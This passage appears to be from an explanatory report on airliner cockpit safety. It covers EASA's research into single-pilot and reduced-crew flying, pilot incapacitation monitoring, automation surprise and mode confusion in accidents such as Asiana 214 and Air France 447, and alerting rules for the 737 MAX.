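The second set of trials, summarised by Rutten and colleagues, used an A320 simulator to study sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom. The lone pilots' workload was comfortable or lower, but they were bored throughout. In 80 percent of crews, pilots reported high fatigue while only one pilot was at the controls. Several believed they had briefly fallen asleep or come close to it.

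The trials found no effect of sleep inertia on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, and no difference in how crews handled an engine fire, whether or not it followed such a rest. These results run against the unions' fears. But when the fire began, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit, though for less than three minutes. The trials therefore did not show whether one pilot alone can handle an engine fire as well as two can.

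The study also had few participants. Earlier studies, mostly outside the cockpit, found that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, so a null result from a few crews is weak reassurance. The pilots said it was hard to work as a crew again after the interruption, partly because one of them had just woken up and had missed so much. The researchers had given them no procedure for the handover briefing, and a good one might help.

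Some emergencies would leave no time for a briefing. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this is feasible.

### What 6,300 pilots reported

The project also surveyed European pilots in late 2023 and received 6,300 usable answers. Roelen and colleagues asked the pilots what kinds of incapacitation or impairment they had seen or experienced. Of the 4,161 who gave a usable description, 39 percent mentioned fatigue and 28 percent stomach illness. Many had fallen asleep at the controls or seen a colleague do so. On average, pilots had asked colleagues about their fitness 43 times in their careers because of fatigue and about nine times for medical reasons.

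The survey is better evidence for the ranking of causes than for their rates. On average, respondents reported taking control because of a colleague's total incapacitation about once in 20 years of flying. At roughly 500 hours a year, that would be once in 10,000 hours, more than 200 times the rate in the American study. The survey did not define its terms strictly, so respondents might have counted a sleeping pilot as totally incapacitated. A few extreme answers also raised the average, including one pilot's claim of 13 such cases a year. Pilots who had experienced such incidents were probably also more likely to respond.

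The ranking still matters for design because the most common problem is a tired pilot, while a manufacturer might start with heart attacks and strokes, which are dramatic and which the 1% rule was made for. eMCO would leave a tired pilot alone with little to do. The resting pilot would come back with more sleep, but nobody has shown that this benefit outweighs the danger while the other pilot flies alone.

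### What EASA's researchers concluded

In June 2025, Rutten and colleagues concluded that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO. EASA adopted the conclusion, with the qualifications that it used present cockpits as the reference and applied "within the limits of the research".

The researchers found too little evidence that eMCO is safe, which is enough to prevent approval because whoever wants the change must prove its safety. They did not measure an accident rate for eMCO or find that it must be unsafe. Because the samples were small, the trials may have missed some dangers, and some of the observed problems may be rare.

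The manufacturers' secrecy explains part of the gap. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report that Airbus presented seven design aims in 2022, including managing drowsiness, reducing the risk of error and allowing a safe toilet break, but that manufacturers gave no details of how they would meet them. A company has commercial reasons to withhold such details, but it cannot then expect outsiders to give it credit for them.

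Rutten and colleagues went through more than 20 situations, from a fuel leak to an unruly passenger, and kept finding that nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions, a problem that more disclosure would not solve. A system could check predictable tasks, for example by detecting that the pilot is about to shut down the wrong engine. But they found no technology or procedure that could check every decision, and pilots who check their own work may repeat the original error.

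Toilet breaks are another obstacle. A lone pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between breaks on average, which is less than a 150-minute shift. A pilot who can't wait would have to call back a colleague who may still be half asleep.

The project reached a similar conclusion on SiPO, but on less evidence, because it ran no SiPO trials. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found that the aircraft would need to detect an incapacitated pilot almost instantly near the ground and then abort the take-off or land by itself. Such an aircraft could fly without a pilot. The pilot on board would mostly monitor it and have to make difficult decisions at short notice after hours of boredom.

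### What could replace the second pilot

A system that monitors the pilot would have to detect impairment as well as a colleague in the next seat. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly impaired, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. That speed is not a very demanding standard for cruise, but a colleague may notice many different signs, including closing eyes, pale skin, sweating or a strange answer, and can ask a question to make sure.

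Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that measures every aspect of incapacitation. Cameras can track eyelids, although sunglasses and changing light interfere. Electrodes can record heart or brain activity, but pilots would have to wear them, and movement distorts the signal. European privacy law may also prevent airlines from collecting such medical data.

False alarms are a further problem, because real incapacitation is so rare. If a monitor wrongly reported a collapse once in 1,000 hours, then at the American rate of 0.45 incapacitations per million hours, its false alarms would wake the resting pilot more than 2,000 times for each real case. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. Drowsiness is much more common, so a drowsiness alarm would be right more often, and it could wake the pilot at the controls without disturbing the other.

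A simpler method is to monitor the pilot's use of the controls. Boeing has a system that displays a message if nobody has touched certain switches or the radio for a set time. A similar system for Airbus, tested with 28 pilots on 28 flights in the early 2000s, could not reliably detect fatigue from the pilots' inputs alone. In cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. A system could require a regular response, as vigilance devices in trains do, but a drowsy person can learn to give one without thinking.

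Flight attendants could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes. They would probably notice if the pilot were unconscious, but later than a second pilot would, and they might miss subtle confusion. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

Ground support could restore some of the sharing and checking. One person on the ground might watch several flights and help whichever has a problem. This would need a secure data link and an operator who can quickly understand an unfamiliar emergency after a long quiet shift. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would avoid some of these difficulties, but Roelen and van Droogenbroeck see no benefit over putting that pilot in the cockpit.

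Automatic landing is the most developed substitute for a second pilot taking over. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells an emergency system called Autoland for small aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It selects an airport, flies there, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands and stops.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency in Colorado on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, and Autoland took over and landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The system automatically radioed that a pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said afterwards that both pilots had put on oxygen masks, stayed conscious and chosen to leave the system on.

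The flight is good evidence that such a system can find an airport and land in ordinary traffic. But the system reacted to the loss of pressure, and its message about the pilots was wrong, so the flight is no evidence that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot. One success is also far from enough to show that the system would work 999 times in 1,000, as the 1% calculation would require of a lone pilot's backup.

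On an airliner, the same function would have to handle a larger aircraft, longer runways and damage that might disable the autopilot. Some parts exist, such as Airbus's automatic emergency descents and collision-avoidance manoeuvres. For eMCO, the automation would mostly need to keep the aircraft flying safely until the other pilot arrived, which is much easier than landing it.

### The "smart cockpit"

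EASA now wants manufacturers to develop the new equipment for cockpits with two pilots first. Its "Smart Cockpit" would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation, and provide some protection against security threats. EASA would consider whether these technologies could support a smaller crew only if they prove their benefit in normal two-pilot flying. This largely meets the European Cockpit Association's demand that new safety systems go into today's cockpits.

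EASA set no date for any of these steps in its conclusion. Its rulemaking programme had included a task to introduce eMCO, but the agency says the programme will now concentrate on equipment for two-pilot crews. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) adds 12 rulemaking tasks, none about flying with fewer pilots. One would bring the alerting systems of existing large aircraft closer to current standards. eMCO therefore looks unlikely to start soon in Europe, whatever the manufacturers' equipment can do.

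Two-pilot flights are useful for testing a pilot monitor because the second pilot can confirm whether an alarm was real and report cases the monitor missed. They are much less useful for learning how alert a pilot stays after two hours alone, or how soon a pilot can make a sound decision after actually sleeping. Answering those questions requires longer trials with real sleep, more crews and a comparison group of ordinary two-pilot flights. The German Aerospace Center, which ran the A350 trials, plans further work on sleep inertia and ways to shorten it.

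## Why pilots are surprised by their automation

An automation surprise happens when the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Most are harmless, but some aircraft have crashed while the automation was working as designed, or after a fault that lasted about a minute.

Automation surprises pilots in two main ways. A pilot may misunderstand how the modes work and so mispredict what the aircraft will do, even while watching the displays closely. Or a pilot may know the modes well but have stopped checking which one is active. Better training or simpler modes can correct a misunderstanding, but a pilot who has stopped checking needs something to draw their attention back to the active mode. In accidents, the two problems often occur together.

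Mode confusion occurs when a pilot acts on a wrong belief about which mode is active. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One knob on its autopilot panel set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The crew needed an angle of 3.3 degrees. French investigators thought the panel was probably in descent-rate mode, in which an entry of 33 means 3,300 feet per minute, nearly four times the rate the crew wanted.

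### How often surprises happen

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out how often automation surprises pilots in ordinary flying. They recruited respondents through the Dutch pilots' union, pilots' websites and preflight briefings, and asked each about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" They estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year. The median respondent made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights.

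Fewer than 10 percent of these events left the aircraft in a state the crew did not want, and only one caused damage. De Boer and Hurts estimated that a pilot has a surprise worth reporting to the authorities once every one to three years. One respondent had programmed a new approach while already flying one, and the aircraft headed back towards the starting point. He understood why at once and was surprised only for a moment.

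Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and during duty periods of over eight hours. De Boer and Hurts concluded that the surprises came more from the complexity of the systems and their interfaces than from errors in pilots' thinking.

The survey depends on pilots' memory, and it misses surprises they never noticed or did not survive. It is therefore good evidence that ordinary surprises are frequent and mild, but it provides little evidence about the rare dangerous ones. If 100,000 pilots each reported three surprises a year, the total would be 300,000, so even rare dangerous ones could matter a great deal.

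### What pilots don't know about the modes

Sarter and Woods (1993) carried out the classic studies of how well pilots understand their automation, reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15 percent) replied. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. Because so few pilots replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to, the incidents they described are more useful than the percentages.

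The largest group of incidents involved vertical navigation, the mode in which the flight management system calculates and flies the descent. In one, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots worked out what was wrong and started the descent, the computer commanded a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to the maximum allowed.

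Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Designers include some of these changes to keep the aircraft within safe limits. For example, a pilot may select a rate of climb that is too steep for the thrust available. As the speed drops, the automation switches from the selected rate to a mode that protects the speed. The climb rate then changes sharply, although neither pilot has touched anything. A pilot who remembers only the last button pressed will be wrong about which mode is active.

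Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of them had flown highly automated airliners for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern.

Unusual situations were much harder for the pilots. Sarter and Woods asked each one how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle is still driving the thrust levers forward, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. When asked about it directly, three of them realised they had forgotten it, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case.

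The pilots also had to explain how to leave the automatic approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams. A pilot may need to do this if a controller suddenly turns the aircraft away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. Six pilots in the survey had met this problem on real flights. In one case, the crew pressed the buttons for holding altitude and turning to a heading, and when neither worked, they switched everything off.

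One test examined whether pilots noticed a failure as well as whether they understood it. Sarter and Woods made the signal for the descent slope fail during the final approach, and the slope indication and flight director bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

The study was small and used a 1980s aircraft, and a pilot who described the wrong take-off procedure might have done better with a hand on the levers as they moved. Still, it explains how such gaps can persist through a thousand hours of flying. Pilots get by with a few familiar modes, and situations that would expose a misunderstanding are rare. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Pilots' ratings of their own knowledge, including those in the survey, may therefore be too high. Two decades later, PARC/CAST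 found that training had not eliminated errors with flight management systems.

### An altitude overshoot, step by step

A computer can search for situations in which the automation would behave differently from what a pilot expects. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrated this with an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

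The crew had to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude. He also selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Just above 4,000 feet he switched to a mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began to level off, and a tenth of a second after that he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet without levelling off. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and he levelled off at about 5,500.

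The capture function had in fact armed. When the aircraft got close to the selected altitude, the autopilot entered a separate "altitude capture" pitch mode to fly the curve into level flight, and it disarmed the capture function at the same moment. The captain then turned the wheel, which replaced the new pitch mode with a plain climb that had no upper limit. The only sign that the aircraft was vulnerable to this was that the label "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the flight mode annunciator.

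Rushby described the autopilot as a state machine, meaning a list of possible states with rules for moving between them. He needed only two variables, the pitch mode and whether the capture was armed. For the pilot he wrote a simpler machine with one variable. In the pilot's model, the capture is either on or off, and once on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two machines agree as long as

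pilot believes capture is on = capture is armed, or pitch mode is altitude capture.

A program called a model checker then searched the possible sequences of events for one that broke this condition. It found one in a quarter of a second.

| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Autopilot's capture | Pilot's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Not armed | Off | Yes |
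| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Armed | On | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | Not armed | On | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Not armed | On | No |

Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had found the same flaw by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft levelled off. Rushby put this repair into his model and the program found a new mismatch. If the pilot pressed the altitude hold button on the way up, the autopilot would now cancel the capture, but the pilot's mental model would still show it as armed. He corrected that and found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel the capture after the aircraft had begun to level off, the aircraft would continue levelling off. After one more change, the program checked all seven states the system could reach and found no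 mismatches.

The example is tiny, and Rushby did not claim that his rules matched the real MD-88. The pilot's model was his own guess at what a reasonable pilot might believe. The method can show that a surprise is possible, but not how often it would happen. Even so, the repairs are a good argument for checking by machine, because two experts fixed one fault in a system this small and created another. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined model checking with simulation to find possible surprises early in a design.

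### Complacency under reliable automation

Knowing exactly how the capture worked would have helped the MD-88 captain only if he had noticed the label disappear. Pilots often miss such cues. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and found that the pilots watched speed, altitude and heading far more than the mode labels. The pilots often failed to confirm the modes they had selected, and missed changes the automation made by itself.

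One explanation is complacency, the tendency to check automation less because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on target by hand and manage its fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

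The automated routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching its misses. But when people had nothing to do except monitor, they caught the misses very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

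The result therefore depends on competing tasks. Someone with three tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling. A pilot who is talking to a controller and planning a descent is in the same position. The experiment was much simpler than a cockpit, with no colleague and no danger. But its automation failed several times an hour, and an airline pilot may go years without seeing a comparable failure, so the effect could be stronger in a cockpit.

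Experience does not seem to remove complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. The same was true of automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice or misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. Working in a team did not prevent automation bias either, which is another reason not to treat two pilots' checks as independent.

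### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still in training on the 777, and the pilot monitoring was his instructor. A third pilot sat behind them. The radio beam that marks the descent slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye.

Five miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal path. At about 1,600 feet, with less than a minute and a half to go, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode flies towards the altitude set on the autopilot panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb and the autothrottle added thrust.

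The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed. The annunciator showed HOLD, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

At 500 feet, about 35 seconds before impact, the aircraft was close to the correct path, and its speed had just fallen to the intended 137 knots. But the engines were still at idle, and it was sinking at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the approach, but they continued, and the speed kept falling. At 200 feet it was below 120 knots, and the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was far too low. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward a few seconds later, but the engines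 needed time to respond. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would not let the speed get too low. In most modes, the 777's autothrottle does add thrust when the aircraft gets too slow, but in HOLD it does not. The logic is harder still to follow because it also depends on the flight directors. If both pilots' flight directors had been off, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed, but the instructor's was on.

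The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, switching off automatic speed control without meaning to, failing to monitor the speed and abandoning the approach too late. It listed the complexity of the automation, Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, and fatigue as contributing factors. The pilots could have prevented the crash either by knowing that they had to control the speed themselves in HOLD or by noticing the speed falling on the main display, where the drop was visible for half a minute.

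### Air France Flight 447

The Asiana crew did not notice that the automation had stopped controlling their speed. Air France Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Its crew noticed at once that the automation had disconnected, but they never understood what the aircraft did next.

At about 02:02 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots remained at the controls. At 02:10:05, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors. The speed readings dropped, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a reduced mode without the usual stall protection. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew could have held its attitude and thrust steady until the readings came back. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and continued safely.

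The pilot flying took control and corrected a roll, but he also pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly. Within about ten seconds, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds and read out the change to alternate law. The aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and the other co-pilot told him to go back down. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

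At 02:10:51 the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back, and at about 38,000 feet the aircraft stalled. Around this time the ice cleared and the speed readings became usable again. The flight director bars had disappeared and come back several times. French investigators thought the bars might have encouraged him to pull up, because at some points they were guiding him into a climb.

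The captain returned at about 02:11:40. The aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up, and the air was meeting the wings at such a steep angle that the measured speed was below 60 knots. The computers treated a speed that low as invalid and switched off the stall warning. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning came back. To the crew, the correct action of lowering the nose therefore appeared to set off the warning, while raising the nose appeared to stop it.

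The pilot flying said he had the impression they were going crazily fast, and he briefly extended the speedbrakes. The captain had been away for less than ten minutes and could not work out what had happened either. None of the three pilots said the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

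Mode confusion explains only part of this accident. The co-pilot correctly read the new control mode aloud, but neither pilot acted on the fact that pulling back could stall the aircraft in that mode. The crew also failed at flying by hand at high altitude, which raises the separate question of lost skill. The stall warning also stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, which no crew would expect.

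### Startle and surprise

French investigators thought that the shock of the disconnection played a large part in the first few seconds of the Air France emergency. Psychologists distinguish startle from surprise, though pilots tend to treat them as the same thing. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a loud alarm. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up, and the strongest effects pass within seconds. Surprise is the response to an event that contradicts a person's expectations, and it lasts until the person finds an explanation for the event. A pilot can be surprised without being startled, as when an aircraft quietly fails to descend.

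In 2017, Annemarie Landman and colleagues in the Netherlands set out a model of how startle and surprise interact. A pilot understands a situation through a "frame", a mental explanation that links what the instruments show to what should happen next. When the frame fails, finding another takes effort and deliberate attention. Startle and stress draw attention towards whatever seems threatening, which makes a new frame harder to find, and the continuing confusion adds to the stress. The model fits Flight 447 well, although a cockpit recording cannot show what the pilots were thinking.

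Landman's group also tested the effect directly by having 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, both with and without warning. Pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them, even though they had just practised it. In a later experiment, 20 pilots practised a series of aircraft control problems, half of them in a varied, unpredictable way and half in a predictable way. The first group did better when a new problem surprised them. Both experiments were small, and a simulator can't reproduce the fear of a real emergency. But the results cast doubt on any test in which pilots know what is coming, including some that manufacturers use to show that crews will respond correctly.

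Some airline pilots now use a routine called the Reset Method to recover their composure before they act. Researchers had tested such routines only in simulators, so *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots who had the method available in everyday flying. Overall, the pilots felt that it reduced stress and left them better prepared mentally. The survey collected users' opinions, so it doesn't show whether the pilots made better decisions.

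### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Accident reports often say that a crew was complacent or had lost situation awareness. In 2004 the human error researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that such terms only rename what needs explaining. For example, saying that the Asiana crew lost awareness of their speed only means that they did not know how slow they were, which everyone already knew. Dekker and Hollnagel compared the terms to folk psychology and objected that explanations using them could not be proved wrong. If a crew misses something, an investigator can always say that they were complacent and cite the miss as proof.

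Some definitions of automation complacency make it the same thing as poor monitoring, so complacency in that sense cannot cause poor monitoring. For example, *By the Book* (Bhana, 2010), a survey of pilots at a US airline, defines it broadly as an operator no longer supervising and monitoring the automation appropriately.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure these states separately from the outcome. An experimenter can freeze a simulation, blank the displays and ask the pilot for the aircraft's speed and altitude. Awareness is different from performance, because a pilot may score badly and still land safely, or score well and make a poor decision. They also argued that the terms yield predictions that could be proved false. In the 1993 experiment, for example, people could have monitored the steady automation as well as the changing one, but they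 monitored it less well.

It is still unclear how much monitoring is enough. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that nobody can watch every instrument all the time, so even an ideal monitor will miss some failures. An investigator who calls a pilot complacent should therefore be able to say how often the pilot ought to have looked. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that complacency has to be judged against such a standard, but nobody has worked one out for most cockpit tasks.

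De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tried to settle part of the dispute with data from the Dutch survey. They compared two accounts of why pilots are surprised. In Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency account, people trust the automation too much and stop attending to it. In the other, pilots are constantly trying to make sense of a complicated situation and are surprised when their explanation breaks down. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if the complacency account were right, a surprise would sharply reduce trust, an alarm or a colleague would usually reveal the problem, and pilots would name too much trust as a cause.

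De Boer and Dekker found little sign of this. Of the pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent said their trust had not changed. The respondent had discovered the problem in 89 percent of cases, an alerting system in 7 percent and the other pilot in 5 percent. They concluded that the sense-making account fitted better.

The test was weaker than it looks because the survey asked pilots to remember a moment when they had wondered what the automation was doing, which selects the surprises they noticed. People are also unlikely to recognise their own complacency. The answers about causes are even harder to interpret. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 percent of the events, and de Boer and Dekker counted this as a lack of understanding, reasoning that aircraft systems seldom fail. But the pilots could have chosen lack of knowledge from the same list, and only 19 percent did.

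De Boer and Dekker's percentage for complacency is also not comparable with their percentage for malfunctions. Pilots named too much trust in 38 cases, which the paper gives as 12 percent. That is a share of the 315 causes the pilots named, whereas the 63 percent for malfunctions can only be a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust comes to 21 percent, so pilots may have blamed it about as often as lack of knowledge.

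Complacency is a real effect in the laboratory, where researchers can vary the automation and observe how monitoring changes. But it is a poor conclusion to an accident investigation because it doesn't explain why a particular crew stopped looking. The NTSB found more specific reasons for Asiana 214: an approach that kept the crew busy, fatigue, and a pilot who expected the autothrottle to control the speed because nobody had properly taught him when it would not.

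## How displays, alerts and override controls keep the crew informed

The label that could have warned the Asiana crew was on their displays, but none of them registered it. An interface therefore has to do more than display the right information. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a page of Europe's design standard for large aircraft with its official guidance, expects a trained crew to "know what the system is doing and why". Pilots also need to know what the system will do next and how close it is to its limits.

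### What the crew need to see

Current cockpits are best at showing what the automation is doing. The flight mode annunciator names the active modes, and on most types a box appears around a new label for several seconds. The display works less well when pilots have to notice a change from a missing label, as on the MD-88, or when they misunderstand what a label means, as with HOLD on the 777.

The annunciator also lists modes that are armed but not yet active, and the map marks where the aircraft should reach its selected altitude or begin its descent. These predictions hold only while the modes stay the same.

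Displays seldom show why a system's behavior has changed. When ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France 447, messages showed that the autopilot had disconnected and the control mode had changed. No message showed that disagreement between the speed readings had caused this, so the crew had to work it out from the messages they did have.

Limits are easy to see when the display puts them next to the current value. The speed scale has coloured bands at the lowest and highest safe speeds, so a pilot can watch the margin shrink. It is much harder to see how much the autopilot is compensating. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust on one outer engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further, but no alert drew attention to this while the captain watched the falling speed. When he disconnected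 the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered it.

These gaps matter because a crew that misreads the mode can quickly run out of speed or height. *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State* (2023), which Thailand's aviation regulator, CAAT, wrote for airlines, warns that mode confusion often leads crews to mismanage the aircraft's energy, its combination of speed and height.

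### Ranking alerts and holding them back

Certification rules rank alerts by how soon the crew must respond. A warning, such as an engine fire, requires immediate action. A caution requires immediate attention but allows the crew to act later. An advisory only requires the crew to be aware. Warnings are red and cautions amber, and EASA discourages other uses of these colours because they would make pilots less likely to notice a real alert. It also asks designers to prevent spoken messages and tones from competing, since pilots cannot go back to a sound they missed.

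Designers also hold back some alerts when they would do more harm than good. Airbus airliners suppress most minor alerts during take-off, until the aircraft reaches about 1,500 feet. A crew that stopped at high speed because of a minor fault might run off the runway, but could easily deal with the fault in the air.

Such inhibition is reliable only when the assumptions behind it hold. Airbus's designers assumed that angle-of-attack readings were unreliable at very low speeds, which is reasonable on the ground. On Flight 447, logic based on that assumption silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalled.

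When several alerts go off at once, the cause can be hard to find because each alert indicates an effect. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor set off several alerts, each with its own procedure, and none identified the sensor. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that investigators of both crashes cited confusion amid the alerts as a likely contributor.

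Airbus's monitoring system separates a primary failure from the secondary failures it causes. If a hydraulic system fails, for example, the crew see that failure first and then the equipment it powered. This works well for connections that the designers foresaw. It was less help on Qantas Flight 32, where several unrelated systems had failed at once. A system that always named one cause would sometimes name the wrong one, and the crew might then stop looking for the real one.

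### The law of 2020 and the exemption for the MAX

Most modern airliners list their alerts as ranked text messages on a central screen. The 737, a design from the 1960s, uses lights instead. A master caution light comes on, a label shows which group of systems is affected, and the pilot then finds the light for the specific fault, often on the overhead panel.

After the two MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Starting two years later, the act barred the FAA from approving a new airliner design unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. According to Aviation Week, few people expected the two-year deadline to affect the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but the FAA was examining new designs more closely and neither aircraft was ready in time.

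Boeing asked Congress for an exemption, arguing that a new alerting system would confuse pilots. FLYING reported that the American Airlines pilots' union rejected this argument and said modern alerting reduces startle and confusion when something fails. Boeing's concern has some basis, because many pilots would switch between the new versions and older 737s. But the same argument could keep the old system in production indefinitely, since there would always be older 737s to match.

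The exemption became law on 29 December 2022. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the alerting standard does not apply to designs whose manufacturers applied for approval before 27 December 2020. In return, Congress required two additions to every version of the MAX, or changes the FAA considers equivalent. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other measurements to provide a third value to compare with the two sensors' readings. The other is a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, such as the false stall warning on the Lion Air flights.

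A pilot who can silence false stall warnings can also silence a real one, like the one the crew of Flight 447 disregarded. The two additions therefore make more sense together than separately, because the crew need a reason to believe a warning is false before they turn it off.

The deadlines depended on when the FAA certified the MAX 10, which it did on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). From October 2027 each newly built MAX must have the additions before it can enter service. From October 2029 nobody may fly a MAX without the additions, which Boeing has to pay for. In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA commits to evaluating the changes for the other MAX models and monitoring whether airlines install them on American aircraft in time.

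The MAX 10 is exempt from the 2020 act's alerting standard for new designs, although Ryan describes it as the first airliner certified under the act's full requirements. The two additions deal with the kind of false alert that the MAX crews faced. They help much less when an unrelated failure sets off several alerts, a case the original provision also addressed.

The act also addresses Boeing's assumption that pilots would take "immediate action". Once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations, manufacturers will have to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on tests, analysis or other technical evidence, and take account of what human-factors experts generally accept. Until the FAA has decided what training to require for a new airliner, the act bars manufacturers from offering rebates linked to the amount of training it needs. This removes one commercial reason for keeping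 a new cockpit as similar as possible to the old one.

### Linked and unlinked sticks

Pilots also learn what the aircraft is doing from the controls. On Boeing airliners the two control columns are linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other's column moves too. Airbus pilots each have a small sidestick, and moving one does not move the other. If both pilots use their sticks at once, the computers add the two inputs, up to the limit of a single stick. A voice calls "dual input", and either pilot can take sole control by pressing a button.

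Supporters of linked controls argue that the pilot monitoring can feel the other pilot's inputs without looking for them. On Flight 447 one co-pilot kept pulling back, and the other's sidestick did not move. In December 2014 an AirAsia A320 stalled over the Java Sea while the co-pilot held his stick back and the captain at times pushed forward. All 162 people on board died. Airbus gives the "dual input" call the lowest priority of its voice alerts, so a stall warning can silence it when the pilots most need to know that they are working against each other.

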